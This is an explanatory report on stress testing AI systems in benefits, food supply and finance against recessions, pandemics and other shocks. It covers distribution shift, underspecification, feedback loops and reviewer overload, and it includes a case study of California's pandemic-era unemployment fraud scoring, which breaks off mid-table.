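# Stress testing AI in public services and finance for large societal shocks

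## What a stress test is and where AI is used in public services and finance

A stress test examines how a system performs in a specified scenario that is severe but plausible. Bank supervisors developed the method furthest, mostly after the financial crisis of 2008, when they wanted to know which lenders could survive another one. The idea of stress testing artificial intelligence (AI) is newer. Benefit agencies, supermarkets, aid organisations, banks and investment firms now use AI systems for part of their work, and developers built and checked most of those systems in ordinary times. A societal shock is a sudden event, such as a recession, a pandemic or a government shutdown, that changes conditions for a large population at once. People rely most on these services during a shock, when past data is also least reliable as a guide.

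### How a bank stress test works

A supervisor first writes a scenario that sets quarterly values for variables such as output, unemployment, house prices and interest rates. Models then estimate a bank's losses in that scenario, including, for instance, how many borrowers stop paying when unemployment reaches 9% and how much the bank recovers by selling their homes. The supervisor compares the bank's remaining capital (the shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything) with a threshold. A bank below the threshold faces a consequence, such as having to raise new capital or cut its dividend.

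In simplified form the calculation is:

capital ratio after stress = (starting capital + income − losses) ÷ risk-weighted assets

Risk-weighted assets are the bank's loans and investments, with the riskier ones counted more heavily. A hypothetical bank has £14 billion of capital and £100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a capital ratio of 14%. Over the scenario it earns £3 billion and loses £8 billion, leaving £9 billion of capital. Its surviving borrowers also become riskier, so its risk-weighted assets rise to £120 billion and the ratio drops to 7.5%. The bank passes if the threshold is 7%. But if true losses are a tenth higher than the loss model predicts, at £8.8 billion, the ratio is 6.8% and the bank fails. The reliability of a pass therefore depends on the loss model, which analysts fit to past downturns.

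A single-firm test like this one takes everybody else's behaviour as given. In a real crisis, other firms' reactions are a large part of the problem. If ten funds sell the same bond to raise cash, for example, the price falls and all ten have to sell more. A system-wide test tries to capture these reactions by giving many firms the same scenario and asking what they would do. The organiser works out the combined effect, and the firms then answer again in light of it. The Bank of England calls its version a system-wide exploratory scenario, and its July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes a second one, then under way, on how stress could spread through private markets.

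A reverse stress test starts from a defined failure and works backwards to the conditions that would cause it. For the invented bank, failure means a ratio below 7%, which at £120 billion of risk-weighted assets means losses above £8.6 billion. Testers look for combinations of unemployment, house prices and interest rates that would produce losses that large, and judge how likely those combinations are. The method suits systems whose weak points nobody knows in advance, including many AI systems.

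### What a test of AI has to measure

The scenario, the threshold and the consequence carry over to AI with little change, but the model has a different role. A bank test uses the model as the measuring instrument, while a test of AI examines the model itself. The tester therefore needs some other way of knowing what the right answers would have been, such as who was really entitled to a benefit or which borrowers would have repaid.

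Money is also an inadequate measure of mistakes in public services. A lender's bad decisions eventually appear in its accounts, but a benefit agency that refuses an eligible family saves money. Failing to give aid to someone who qualifies is called an exclusion error. In fraud detection, it usually results from a false positive, an honest claim wrongly flagged as fraudulent. Suppose an agency flags 1,000 claims and 300 turn out to be fraudulent. Its precision, the share of flagged claims that were rightly flagged, is 30%. The agency has also held up the claims of 700 honest people, who would not appear in a report on fraud prevented.

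Delay can do as much harm as refusal. An agency might receive 10,000 claims a week and use software that sends 2% of them, or 200, to staff who can check 250. If a recession raised claims fivefold, and the software sent 4% of them for checking because the new claimants were unlike the old ones, staff would receive 2,000 cases a week and 1,750 of those would join the queue. Within a month about 7,000 people would be waiting, even though the software may not have refused anyone. In food retail the equivalent harm is an empty shelf. Average forecast accuracy can hide this harm, because a forecast that is right for nearly every product may still be wrong for infant formula.

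Correlated failures are errors or outages that strike many users together because they share a model, data or a supplier. If three lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of good applicants, and their errors are independent, all three will refuse about one good applicant in 8,000. If they use the same model on the same data, all three will refuse one in 20. Each lender's error rate is 5% in both cases, so testing a single firm would not reveal the difference.

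A stress test also needs a threshold for failure. Bank supervisors can use a capital ratio set in law, but for a benefit agency or a grocer, someone would have to decide beforehand how many wrongful refusals or days of delay count as failure. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes guidance from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers and markets. According to the article, these firms already face a general expectation to stress-test their AI systems, keep fallback options and know how far they rely on a single model.

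### Economic, supply and institutional shocks

An economic shock changes incomes, jobs, prices or the cost of credit. Benefit claims rise, and borrowers with good records start missing payments. In a supply shock, goods or energy arrive late and at much higher prices, or not at all. An institutional shock occurs when an organisation on which many others depend stops working or changes its rules at short notice. Examples include the US federal shutdown of autumn 2025, which delayed food-assistance payments, and a failure at a large technology supplier. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Milliken and Seers, Reuters, November 2026) reports that the Bank warned about relying on a single provider after recent outages in Microsoft's and Google's cloud services.

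One kind of shock often causes another. The conflict in the Middle East that began in late February 2026 closed the Strait of Hormuz, and oil stayed around $100 a barrel for several months, compared with an average of about $68 over the previous decade. Fertiliser prices also rose sharply. The Bank of England pointed out in July that higher costs for food and manufactured goods take longer than petrol prices to reach households. By November the supply shock had also become an economic one. Milliken and Seers reported the Bank's first interest-rate rise in more than three years and its estimate that mortgage costs would probably rise for 6.5 million households within the next three years. For test designers, this means a grocer's ordering system and a bank's credit model may be affected by the same event months apart, and through quite different data.

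### AI in benefits and food

Most software in a benefit agency is conventional, meaning it applies rules that people wrote, such as the formula that turns income and family size into a monthly payment. Some of it runs on decades-old mainframes. A learned system instead uses a decision rule fitted to data. Learned systems fall into two broad families that need different tests.

Scoring and forecasting models take in a fixed set of facts and produce a number, such as a probability of fraud or next Tuesday's bread sales. The same facts yield the same number until somebody refits the model, so a tester can run data from an old recession through it and count the errors. A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and, with tools, take actions. Its answers can vary with the wording of a question, and sometimes between two attempts at the same question.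 An AI agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Old data is a weak test of an agent, because the agent's actions would have changed what happened next.

In benefits, fraud scoring belongs to the older family. A model fitted to past investigations ranks new claims, and staff check those at the top. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions has used one on requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Document processing can belong to either family, since agencies can build it from older text-recognition models or from LLMs. The software reads payslips, medical letters and identity papers, sorts them and copies the details into a case file. Chat assistants answer claimants' questions about eligibility and deadlines, or help staff find the right rule. A wrong answer to a claimant may leave no trace in the agency's records, since someone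 told that she does not qualify may never apply.

Government inventories list many such systems. US federal agencies publish annual lists of their AI uses, and UK departments publish entries under a common format, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Both help readers find out which systems exist, but they are a poor guide to how much depends on each one, because a pilot and a system used on every claim each count as one entry. The US federal lists also omit much of the software that claimants encounter, because states run unemployment insurance and process applications for food assistance.

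Food companies mainly use AI to forecast demand. A supermarket's model estimates sales of each product in each shop from past sales, prices, promotions, the weather and the calendar. An ordering system then does something close to this sum:

order = expected sales until the next delivery arrives + safety stock − stock already held or on its way

Safety stock is the extra inventory retailers hold in case their forecasts are wrong. They usually calculate it from the size of past forecasting errors and an assumed delivery time. A surge in buying makes the forecast wrong, while a closed port makes the assumed delivery time wrong, and the same software can cope with one and fail at the other. Aid organisations forecast where people will go hungry. The World Food Programme, the United Nations' food aid agency, runs HungerMap Live, which uses machine learning and information on conflict, weather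 and prices to estimate food shortages in places without recent household surveys. An error there can send aid to the wrong district.

### AI in lending and investment

Data on AI adoption is much better for finance than for benefits or food. The main British source is a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA run every two years. Its fourth edition is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 86% of the 196 responding firms used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The rise is probably real, but its size is doubtful. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed after 2024, and that most of the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses. The survey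 was also voluntary, as Berchem (2026) noted in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, and firms with little AI to report had less reason to respond.

The figures on the type of AI matter more for testing than the headline figure, because generative AI is harder to test on old data. Generative AI, which includes LLMs, made up 56% of the systems that firms reported. The nearest comparable figure for 2024 was 17%, though that was a share of use cases, not systems. Operations and IT accounted for around 31% of deployments.

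AI agents are common but usually have little autonomy. Lewis Silkin reports that 80% of respondents already deploy them, mostly to recommend actions that a person then approves and carries out. Only 2% of the 105 respondents, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or initiate payments.

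Firms already depend on outside suppliers, which provided 39% of all reported AI systems and 53% of those that firms rated highly material. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of reported provider relationships, and the three largest sellers of access to AI models for 54%. While 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, only 24% did so for systems they had bought. A bank that lacks this understanding would struggle to stress test a bought system without the supplier's help.

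Lending is the oldest of these uses. A credit model, fitted to the records of past loans, estimates the probability that an applicant will default, and the lender refuses applicants above some cut-off. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports on a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, of whom 299 said that their banks used AI in credit and risk decisions. That figure covers both traditional predictive models and generative AI, so it mostly confirms that banks use statistical models. The findings on supervision are more informative. Only 19% monitored in real time for drift, the gradual change in incoming data away from the data a model was fitted to, and 42% had no defined way to switch off a model that crossed preset limits. FT Longitude ran the survey with SAS and Microsoft, and SAS sells risk software to banks, so it has a commercial interest in reporting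 gaps in risk controls. But the British regulators, which have no such interest, also found stronger controls before deployment than after it.

Investment firms are more cautious about letting AI act. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades by itself, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which drew on a Financial Times report. This presumably refers to newer systems such as agents, since conventional trading programs have for decades placed orders without a person approving each one. Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups and 78 of their licensed companies in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports that 30% were using agents and another 25% were piloting them, mainly for finding information, drafting, software work and operations, but also for some trading-related tasks.

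Small investors who use AI have fewer people checking its output. The Paypers reports an FCA figure that about 80% of less-experienced investors aged 18 to 40 have used AI for help with their investments. The FCA's chief executive told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that UK financial regulation does not cover general-purpose chatbots that give information rather than individual recommendations. If the market fell and many of these investors consulted the same few chatbots on the same afternoon, they might get answers that no regulated firm had tested.

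### AI in a shock and AI as the cause of one

This report covers how AI systems behave in a shock, not whether AI itself sets one off. Press coverage often confuses the two. A headline such as Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) could describe a test of either.

*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), a letter from the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability to Parliament's Treasury Committee, discusses financial firms' use of AI separately from the risks of AI investment and adoption in the wider economy. In the July stability report, Bank staff then worked through an example of a shock caused by AI, in which investors lose faith in the profits of AI companies. US shares fall 45% over six quarters, the extra interest that companies pay compared with governments rises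 by 3.5 percentage points, and UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points. The Bank judged this milder than scenarios that UK banks had already withstood in its 2024 and 2025 stress tests, though the surrounding analysis left out effects through the labour market.

Something like part of that scenario soon happened. 世界新聞網's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫* reported that companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in value in one week of November 2026 and later regained some of it, with little effect on other markets. A lender cannot learn from either the scenario or the November fall whether its credit model would still rank borrowers correctly in a recession. AI can also cause a shock through attacks. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes a Bank exercise for 2027 on how firms would respond to cyber incidents involving advanced AI.

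Two cases are harder to classify. The first is herding, in which trading agents respond to a shock by all selling at once and make it worse. Breeden mentions simulation work on when AI agents might do this, and that work falls within the subject because it concerns what the systems do under stress. The second is an economic shock in which AI causes job losses. A benefit agency's software would have to process the claims whatever the cause, but the cause would still affect the test, because laid-off office workers have different earnings histories, savings and paperwork from the waiters and shop staff who lost their jobs in the pandemic.

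## Theory: why a learned system can fail in a shock

Developers of a learned system usually hold back some of their old cases and count the finished model's errors on them. This count predicts future errors only if future cases come from the same distribution, with the same mix of people and the same links between people's circumstances and the outcome. A recession or pandemic changes the mix, the links or both.

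In an invented example, a benefit agency uses a model to detect fraud. In an ordinary week it receives 100,000 claims, of which 5% are fraudulent. The model flags 80% of the fraudulent claims (4,000) and wrongly flags 2% of the 95,000 honest ones (1,900). Its precision, the share of the 5,900 flagged claims that are fraudulent, is therefore 68%. Staff can check 10,000 flagged claims a week, so they keep up easily.

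### Three forms of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to fit a model and the data it receives in use. Let x be the facts about a case, such as income and job history, and y the outcome, such as fraud or default. P(x) describes how common each set of facts is, P(y) how common each outcome is, and P(y|x) how likely an outcome is given the facts. A fraud score estimates P(y|x).

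In a covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. This can do harm even though the model treats each person as before. Suppose the invented model wrongly flags 1% of honest claimants with steady wages and 21% of those with irregular income. Only 5% of honest claimants normally have irregular income, so the overall rate is 2%. If a lockdown closes restaurants and theatres, raising that share to 45%, the overall rate becomes 10%. An agency that had measured the two groups separately could have predicted the increase.

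In a label shift, the frequency of each outcome, P(y), changes, but P(x|y) is stable because each outcome looks the same as before. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia model fitted to chest X-rays when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January, its predictions suddenly put the rate at 5%. Pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, but the model's probabilities reflect the old rate, so the true figure may be higher than 5%.

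A concept shift is a change in P(y|x) itself. For example, a sudden drop in declared income might be a reasonable sign of fraud in a normal year, but not in a month when thousands of employers cut hours.

Without outcome data, the agency can directly observe only a change in P(x). It has the facts of every claim on the day it arrives and can compare them with last year's, but it learns the outcome only after an investigation, if at all. If P(y|x) changes and P(x) does not, the incoming claims look the same as before, and *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) describes this shift as unidentifiable without outcomes.

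Label shift is a partial exception. Lipton and colleagues showed that the new outcome rate can be worked out from the model's own output, provided that P(x|y) really is stable. For the invented model the calculation is:

share of claims flagged = 0.80 × fraud rate + 0.02 × (1 − fraud rate)

Under this assumption, a rise in the share of claims flagged from 5.9% to 9.8% would mean that the fraud rate had risen from 5% to 10%. But it is hard to know whether the assumption holds. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without restrictions on the model, its accuracy on new data can be determined only if the old data, the new inputs and some assumption about the shift together fix a single P(y|x), the probability of each outcome given the inputs. Otherwise, the same inputs are compatible with quite different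 error rates.

Another invented case shows how different they can be. Suppose 10% of claims name a newly opened bank account, and 32% of those are fraudulent, compared with 2% of the rest. In a shock, the agency sees the share with new accounts rise to 30%, but the overall fraud rate depends on why it rose. If only the mix of claimants has changed, 11% of all claims are now fraudulent. If fraud has become more common but looks the same as before, 40% are. If laid-off workers are opening accounts to receive their first benefit payment, fraud among the new accounts might be 8%, which puts the overall rate below 4%.

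The kind of shift that is hardest to see also appears to be common. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared 172 pairs of distributions from eight tabular datasets of the kind lenders and agencies use. The most frequent changes were in P(y|x), the relation between facts and outcomes, although machine-learning research has concentrated on changes in P(x). Methods designed to withstand shifts did no better than ordinary ones. The comparison did not focus on crises, but a crisis seems likely to disturb these relations at least as much. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) holds that no model can be robust to arbitrary changes in P(y|x).

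Agencies can still monitor a model's inputs for drift, but an alarm is a poor guide to how much the model's performance has suffered. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight tasks using supply-chain records, such as predicting an order's payment terms or sales office. Lee fitted the models to records from before February 2020, calibrated them on the next few months and tested them on orders after July. Each model produced a set of possible answers that was supposed to contain the right one 90% of the time. This rate, called coverage, fell by 0.1 percentage points in one task and by 77 in another. Standard drift detectors raised an alarm for all eight tasks, but the strength of the alarm barely correlated with the loss of coverage.

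### Underspecification

Ordinary test scores can also fail to show which models will survive a shock. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same score on data held back from training. Let R(f, P) be the average error of model f on cases from distribution P. The procedure could return any model for which R(f, P) is close to the minimum, and arbitrary details, such as the random numbers used to start training, determine which one it returns. Two such models can have very different values of R(f, Q), where Q is the distribution during a shock.

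Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate and the number of days for which a person stays infectious. In the first weeks:

growth rate of infections = transmission rate − 1 ÷ days infectious

Early case counts determine only an epidemic's growth rate. A disease with a transmission rate of 0.3 a day that stays infectious for 10 days grows at 0.2 a day, and so does one with a rate of 0.7 that stays infectious for two days. Both fit the early data equally well. But under the standard equations, 30% of the population is infected at once at the peak of the ten-day disease, compared with less than 5% for the two-day disease. In simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

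They found the same problem in real data. They built 1,000 versions of a genetic model that predicts pressure inside the eye, each using a different choice among closely correlated genetic markers. All the versions scored about equally well on British test data. Their scores varied far more on people classed as non-British, and a version's score on the British data barely predicted its score on the non-British data (rank correlation 0.135).

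A fraud model could have the same weakness. If suspicious claims in ordinary years tend to involve both a recent change of address and a recent change of employer, one model may rely on the address and another on the employer, and both will pass the same test. In a wave of redundancies, many honest claimants have just left an employer but few have moved house. The model that relies on employers would then flag many of them.

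Distribution shift alone should make identically trained models fail in much the same way, whereas underspecification makes them disagree. Lee's later experiment shows both. Lee trained 50 models, differing only in their random seed, to predict an order's shipping conditions. Their average coverage fell from 93.5% on the calibration months to 21.8% on later orders. The confidence intervals imply that a typical model's coverage was within about one point of the average at first and about 27 points away from it afterwards. The worst failures came from models that relied on sales document numbers, very few of which recur, so a more careful choice of inputs would probably have reduced both the drop in coverage and the disagreement.

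Developers can test for this problem at fairly low cost by training the same model many times with different seeds and running every version through the same stress scenario. If the versions disagree widely, the training data do not determine how the system will behave, and a good result for the version in use may be luck. D'Amour and colleagues call such checks stress tests, but they use the term more broadly than bank supervisors do, to mean tests on specially designed inputs.

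### Feedback from decisions to data

So far the shock has come from outside. A model's own decisions can also change the data that developers use for the next version. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, wrote this down by replacing the single distribution of ordinary machine learning with a function, D(θ), the distribution that results when an organisation acts on a model with parameters θ. Retraining then repeats one step:

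next θ = the parameters with the lowest average error on D(current θ)

One of their examples is a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of a group would default at the normal interest rate, and that each percentage point of predicted risk raises interest enough to add half a point to the default rate. If the bank predicts 10%, then 15% default. It retrains and predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. With further retraining, the prediction and the default rate both approach 20%. The model is then accurate, so the bank has no statistical reason to change it, but borrowers are defaulting at twice the rate they would at normal interest.

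If each point of predicted risk added a full point or more of actual risk, the predictions would keep rising. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this. For a loss function (the measure of error that training minimises) that is smooth and strongly curved, retraining settles if:

ε × β ÷ γ < 1

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, β how sensitive the slope of the loss is to a change in the data, and γ how curved the loss is. A recession may well raise ε, because households without savings are less able to absorb a higher interest rate.

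Feedback can occur even if nobody changes their behaviour. An agency discovers fraud only in the claims it investigates, usually those with the highest scores. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated this practice for insurers and found that the model might never learn the true pattern of fraud, however many claims the insurer investigated. The model did appear to learn the pattern when the insurer instead chose claims at random, with better odds for higher scores. This evidence comes from simulations, and the general conditions for success remain a conjecture.

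*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that the resulting error can be as large as the model allows. In lending terms, its example has two groups of applicants, one with 90% of the people and one with 10%, and everyone would repay. The model has a single weight, which can raise the smaller group's score only by lowering the larger group's. The best weight is zero, which treats the groups alike. But a lender that starts with any positive weight approves only the smaller group, observes that they all repay, and retrains to the largest weight permitted. It keeps refusing 90% of applicants, all of them creditworthy, and its records contain no evidence of the mistake.

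Information from outside the model helps, but not enough to remove the feedback loop. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and Friedler, 2017) used a mathematical model to show that police can return to the same neighbourhoods again and again regardless of the true crime rate. Crimes reported by residents only weakened the loop. Tip-offs from the public would probably have a similar effect in benefit fraud. The missing information matters more in a shock because new kinds of fraud appear, and those that don't resemble earlier fraud get low scores and are not investigated. Herding among trading agents is a faster loop of the same kind.

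### Overload of human reviewers

Many organisations rely on a person to catch the model's mistakes before they do harm. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on human review of AI output, points out that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act and similar rules assume reviewers have the capacity to scrutinise what they approve. It argues that review becomes nominal once the volume of material persistently exceeds that capacity. The argument is based on stated conditions, not on measurements of reviewers at work, but the numbers in the fraud example suggest that those conditions could easily arise.

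Suppose the invented agency receives 1,000,000 claims in one week of a shock, and 10% of them are fraudulent. The model still catches 80% of the fraudulent claims but now wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones. The table adds these changes one at a time.

| Change | Flags | Precision | Honest people held up | Weeks of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 5,900 | 68% | 1,900 | 0.6 |
| Ten times as many claims | 59,000 | 68% | 19,000 | 5.9 |
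| Fraud rises from 5% to 10% of claims | 98,000 | 82% | 18,000 | 9.8 |
| Wrong flags rise from 2% to 10% of honest claims | 170,000 | 47% | 90,000 | 17 |

Volume alone would overwhelm the staff, even if the model worked as well as ever. The model's decline adds 72,000 flags, all of honest claimants, and 7.2 weeks of work. These flags account for less than half of the increase in flags but 80% of the honest people held up. The fall in precision from 68% to 47% understates the decline, because the extra fraud alone would have raised precision to 82%, so the fair comparison is between 82% and 47%. The 17-week estimate is a minimum, because it assumes that no more flags arrive in the meantime.

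That week, a manager would know only that the model had flagged 17% of claims instead of 5.9%. If she applied the label-shift formula, she would infer a fraud rate of about 19%, nearly double the true rate, because the formula assumes that the model still flags 2% of honest claims. She might then tighten the checks, even though more than half of the people already in the queue were honest.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, recommends setting a maximum review load in advance. It also proposes tracking how long cases have waited and how often reviewers overrule the system, and adding known errors to the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. When the load exceeds the limit, the organisation should slow the system down, pause low-priority work or add reviewers. These controls are sensible for software agents, but slowing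 down a benefit system means paying people late. Clearing the hypothetical backlog in four weeks would take more than four times the existing staff. Under that pressure, an agency could release the whole queue and pay 80,000 fraudulent claims, or spend so little time on each claim that the check is useless.

### How far retraining and uncertainty estimates help

Developers can respond by retraining the model frequently and having it pass uncertain cases to a person, which works well where outcomes arrive quickly. A supermarket knows by closing time whether today's bread forecast was right, and a model refitted every night can start catching up with panic buying within days. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites work in which fresh real-world data stabilised feedback loops. Developers can sometimes act before outcomes arrive. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting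 Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, used disagreement between models to detect harmful shifts, with few false alarms for harmless ones, and tested the method on a large set of hospital records. But the limit that Garg and colleagues proved still applies, and the method would miss a change in P(y|x) that left the inputs the same, because the models would disagree no more than before.

Retraining fails when outcomes are late. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) defines the data available for retraining at time t as the cases whose outcomes have arrived by t. If every fraud investigation takes 12 weeks, then in the eighth week of a shock the data contain no outcomes for cases from the shock, and retraining only refits the model to earlier cases. Real delays can be longer. In a payment-fraud case in *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), researchers sampled 20 accounts that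 their method had flagged but that were missing from the list of known fraudsters. About 15 months later, the platform had deactivated all 20. A model retrained on the original list would have treated them as honest customers. Loan defaults also take months to appear, and payment holidays can keep them out of the records.

Delays in observing outcomes do less lasting damage to performance estimates than selection in which outcomes are observed. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), if the delay is unrelated to the model or the outcome, the estimates are out of date but otherwise sound. If the model's decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes, the estimates are biased, and waiting does not correct them. An overloaded fraud team has both problems, since its results arrive late and come mainly from the top of the queue.

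Few outcomes are available soon after a shock. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that a flexible model retrained on so little data may fit random noise and become overconfident. It proposes keeping the old model and training a smaller one to predict when the old one is wrong, which requires less data.

A covariate shift is harder to correct when there are no similar past cases. Developers can correct for a shift by weighting each old case by the ratio of new P(x) to old P(x), so that the kinds of case that have become common count for more. But if a government opens a scheme to self-employed people who could never claim before, the old P(x) for them is zero and there are no cases to reweight. The model has to extrapolate to score them, and because of underspecification, models that perform equally well on the old data may extrapolate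 differently.

Uncertainty estimates are also fitted to past data, so they may not reveal such cases. In Lee's worst tasks, the models gave smaller sets of possible answers, a sign of greater confidence, while coverage, the share of sets that contain the correct answer, fell sharply. An adaptive method that widened the sets restored much of the coverage, but in one task with 459 possible answers it did so by listing at least 74% of them. Quarterly retraining raised coverage by about 19 percentage points in one of the three worst tasks, 15 in another and only 2 in the third. None of these gains was statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests.

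A model that does detect its own uncertainty sends more work to people. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested a system that answers only when its confidence is high enough, on a dataset of requests to a chat assistant. When requests outside the system's scope rose to 30% of traffic, its precision fell to 75%. An exact correction brought precision back to 94%, but the system then answered only 46% of requests. A small change in P(y|x) also reduced the number of answers by about half, even with fresh outcome data, and after a larger change the recalibrated system answered nothing. If an agency had a million claims and its model left half of them undecided, staff who can check 10,000 a week would have 500,000 to review.

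Random checks are a more promising use of scarce staff. Suppose the invented agency reserved 500 of its 10,000 weekly checks for claims chosen at random, whether or not the model had flagged them. In the shock week, about 450 of the 500 would turn out to be honest, and the model would have flagged about 45 of those, compared with nine at the old error rate. The agency would therefore learn that its model had deteriorated, and roughly how badly, using 5% of its checking capacity. It would learn this only as fast as staff could settle the 500 cases, so in a shock it would have to settle them first.

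## Records of deployed systems: benefit claims and fraud scoring

California's unemployment insurance programme is a well-documented case of a benefit agency using automated fraud scores during a shock. The state's Employment Development Department (EDD) normally receives about 40,000 claims a week. It received an average of 500,000 a week in the first two months of the pandemic, five times the peak of the Great Recession, according to *Assessing Proposals to Address Unemployment Insurance Fraud* (2022), a brief by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser. EDD began using the scores in December 2020, after it had built up a huge backlog and paid billions of dollars on suspect claims, so the scores cannot explain most of what went wrong that year.

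### The surge in California

EDD first checked each new claim with conventional software, which compared the claimant's details with Social Security and driving-licence records and sent any mismatch to staff. Giving a middle initial instead of a full middle name could count as a mismatch. About 40% of applications went to staff, who could process around 2,000 a day at the start of the pandemic. From May to July 2020 they received an average of 24,000 a day, and by September 1.7 million claims were waiting. A team sent by the governor to investigate found that staff uncovered one fraudulent claim for every 500 they flagged for closer review. The overload resembled the one in the invented fraud example, but an ordinary record check caused it.

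Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA), a temporary programme for self-employed people, who had no employer to confirm their earnings or loss of work. Applicants could also claim for past weeks, so a first payment might be several thousand dollars. Organised criminals used stolen identities to apply.

To speed up payments, EDD managers removed an alert that stopped payment when staff doubted a claimant's identity, mistakenly believing that other safeguards would still block such claims. The California State Auditor's *Significant Weaknesses in EDD's Approach to Fraud Prevention Have Led to Billions* (2021) found that they took four months to reverse the decision. Because of this decision, EDD paid more than $1 billion on almost 77,000 claims from people it never managed to identify, and $490 million to 93,000 people whose identities it later confirmed. About two-thirds of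 the money went to suspect claims, but more than half of the claimants were apparently genuine and would otherwise have waited for payment.

In September EDD overcorrected by telling Bank of America, which issued the benefit debit cards, to freeze 344,000 accounts, with no plan for releasing those of honest claimants. An outside consultant later judged 72,000 of the accounts to be at low risk of fraud. By 10 December EDD had verified about 7,500 people.

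### How EDD used the fraud scores

In October 2020 EDD began sending new claimants to ID.me, a private service that compares a photo or video of a person's face with an identity document. In December EDD hired Pondera, a firm owned by Thomson Reuters, to assign fraud scores to nearly 10 million earlier claims that had not gone through this check. EDD and Pondera identified 1.1 million of these as potentially fraudulent, and EDD stopped payment on all 1.1 million without notice. Claimants had to prove their identity through ID.me or EDD would close their claims permanently.

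EDD itself usually put the number of suspended claims at 1.4 million. In its reply to the Auditor, the California Employment Development Department (2021) wrote that it had asked more than 1.2 million people to verify their identity and over 150,000 to prove their eligibility in other ways, which accounts for most of the difference.

It is unclear whether a machine learning system produced the scores. EDD described the work as applying "industry standard fraud criteria" to its claims, which could mean rules written by people. EPIC (2021), a privacy campaign group, obtained documents about the same supplier's product in Washington, DC, where travelling long distances to shops could raise a benefit recipient's risk score. California may have used different factors. The case is therefore firm evidence about automated scoring in a crisis, but weaker evidence about machine learning.

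Many claimants learned of the suspensions from a weekend tweet. CBS News' *EDD Suspends 'High Risk' Accounts To Weed Out Fraud* reported that EDD did not at first explain how they could restore their payments. EDD then gave people 10 days to prove their identities. According to ABC7, the demand quickly overwhelmed the verification system, and EDD extended the deadline to 30 days. The extension saved people from losing their claims, but anyone who could not complete the check faced a longer period without income.

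The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022) puts the interruption for legitimate claimants at several weeks. In a February 2021 letter to a legislator, EDD's parent body, the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency (2021), stated that most claims restarted within two or three days of EDD learning that the claimant had passed the ID.me check, and that claims with a different name or date of birth took seven to ten days. These times exclude the wait for instructions and the time people spent trying to pass the check, which were probably most of the delay.

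### How often the scores were right

EDD eventually confirmed that at least 600,000 of the 1.1 million flagged claims were legitimate, so the precision of the scores was at most about 45%. In a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission about Thomson Reuters, EPIC (2024) describes the California result as an accuracy rate of 46%, but accuracy would also have to count the nearly 9 million unflagged claims. Nobody has published how many of those were fraudulent. The 600,000 wrong flags were about 6% of all the claims reviewed but more than half of the flags.

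The lower limit on precision is much harder to establish. Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud* reports that by 18 February 2021, EDD had told about 1.1 million people to verify their identities.

| Outcome by 18 February 2021 | People or claims |
|---|---|
| Had verified their identity | 409,000 |
| Never opened the email telling them to verify | 454,000 |
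| Had started but not finished | 10,000 |
| Gave up or could not verify | 71,000 |
| Known or suspected fraud | 67,000 |

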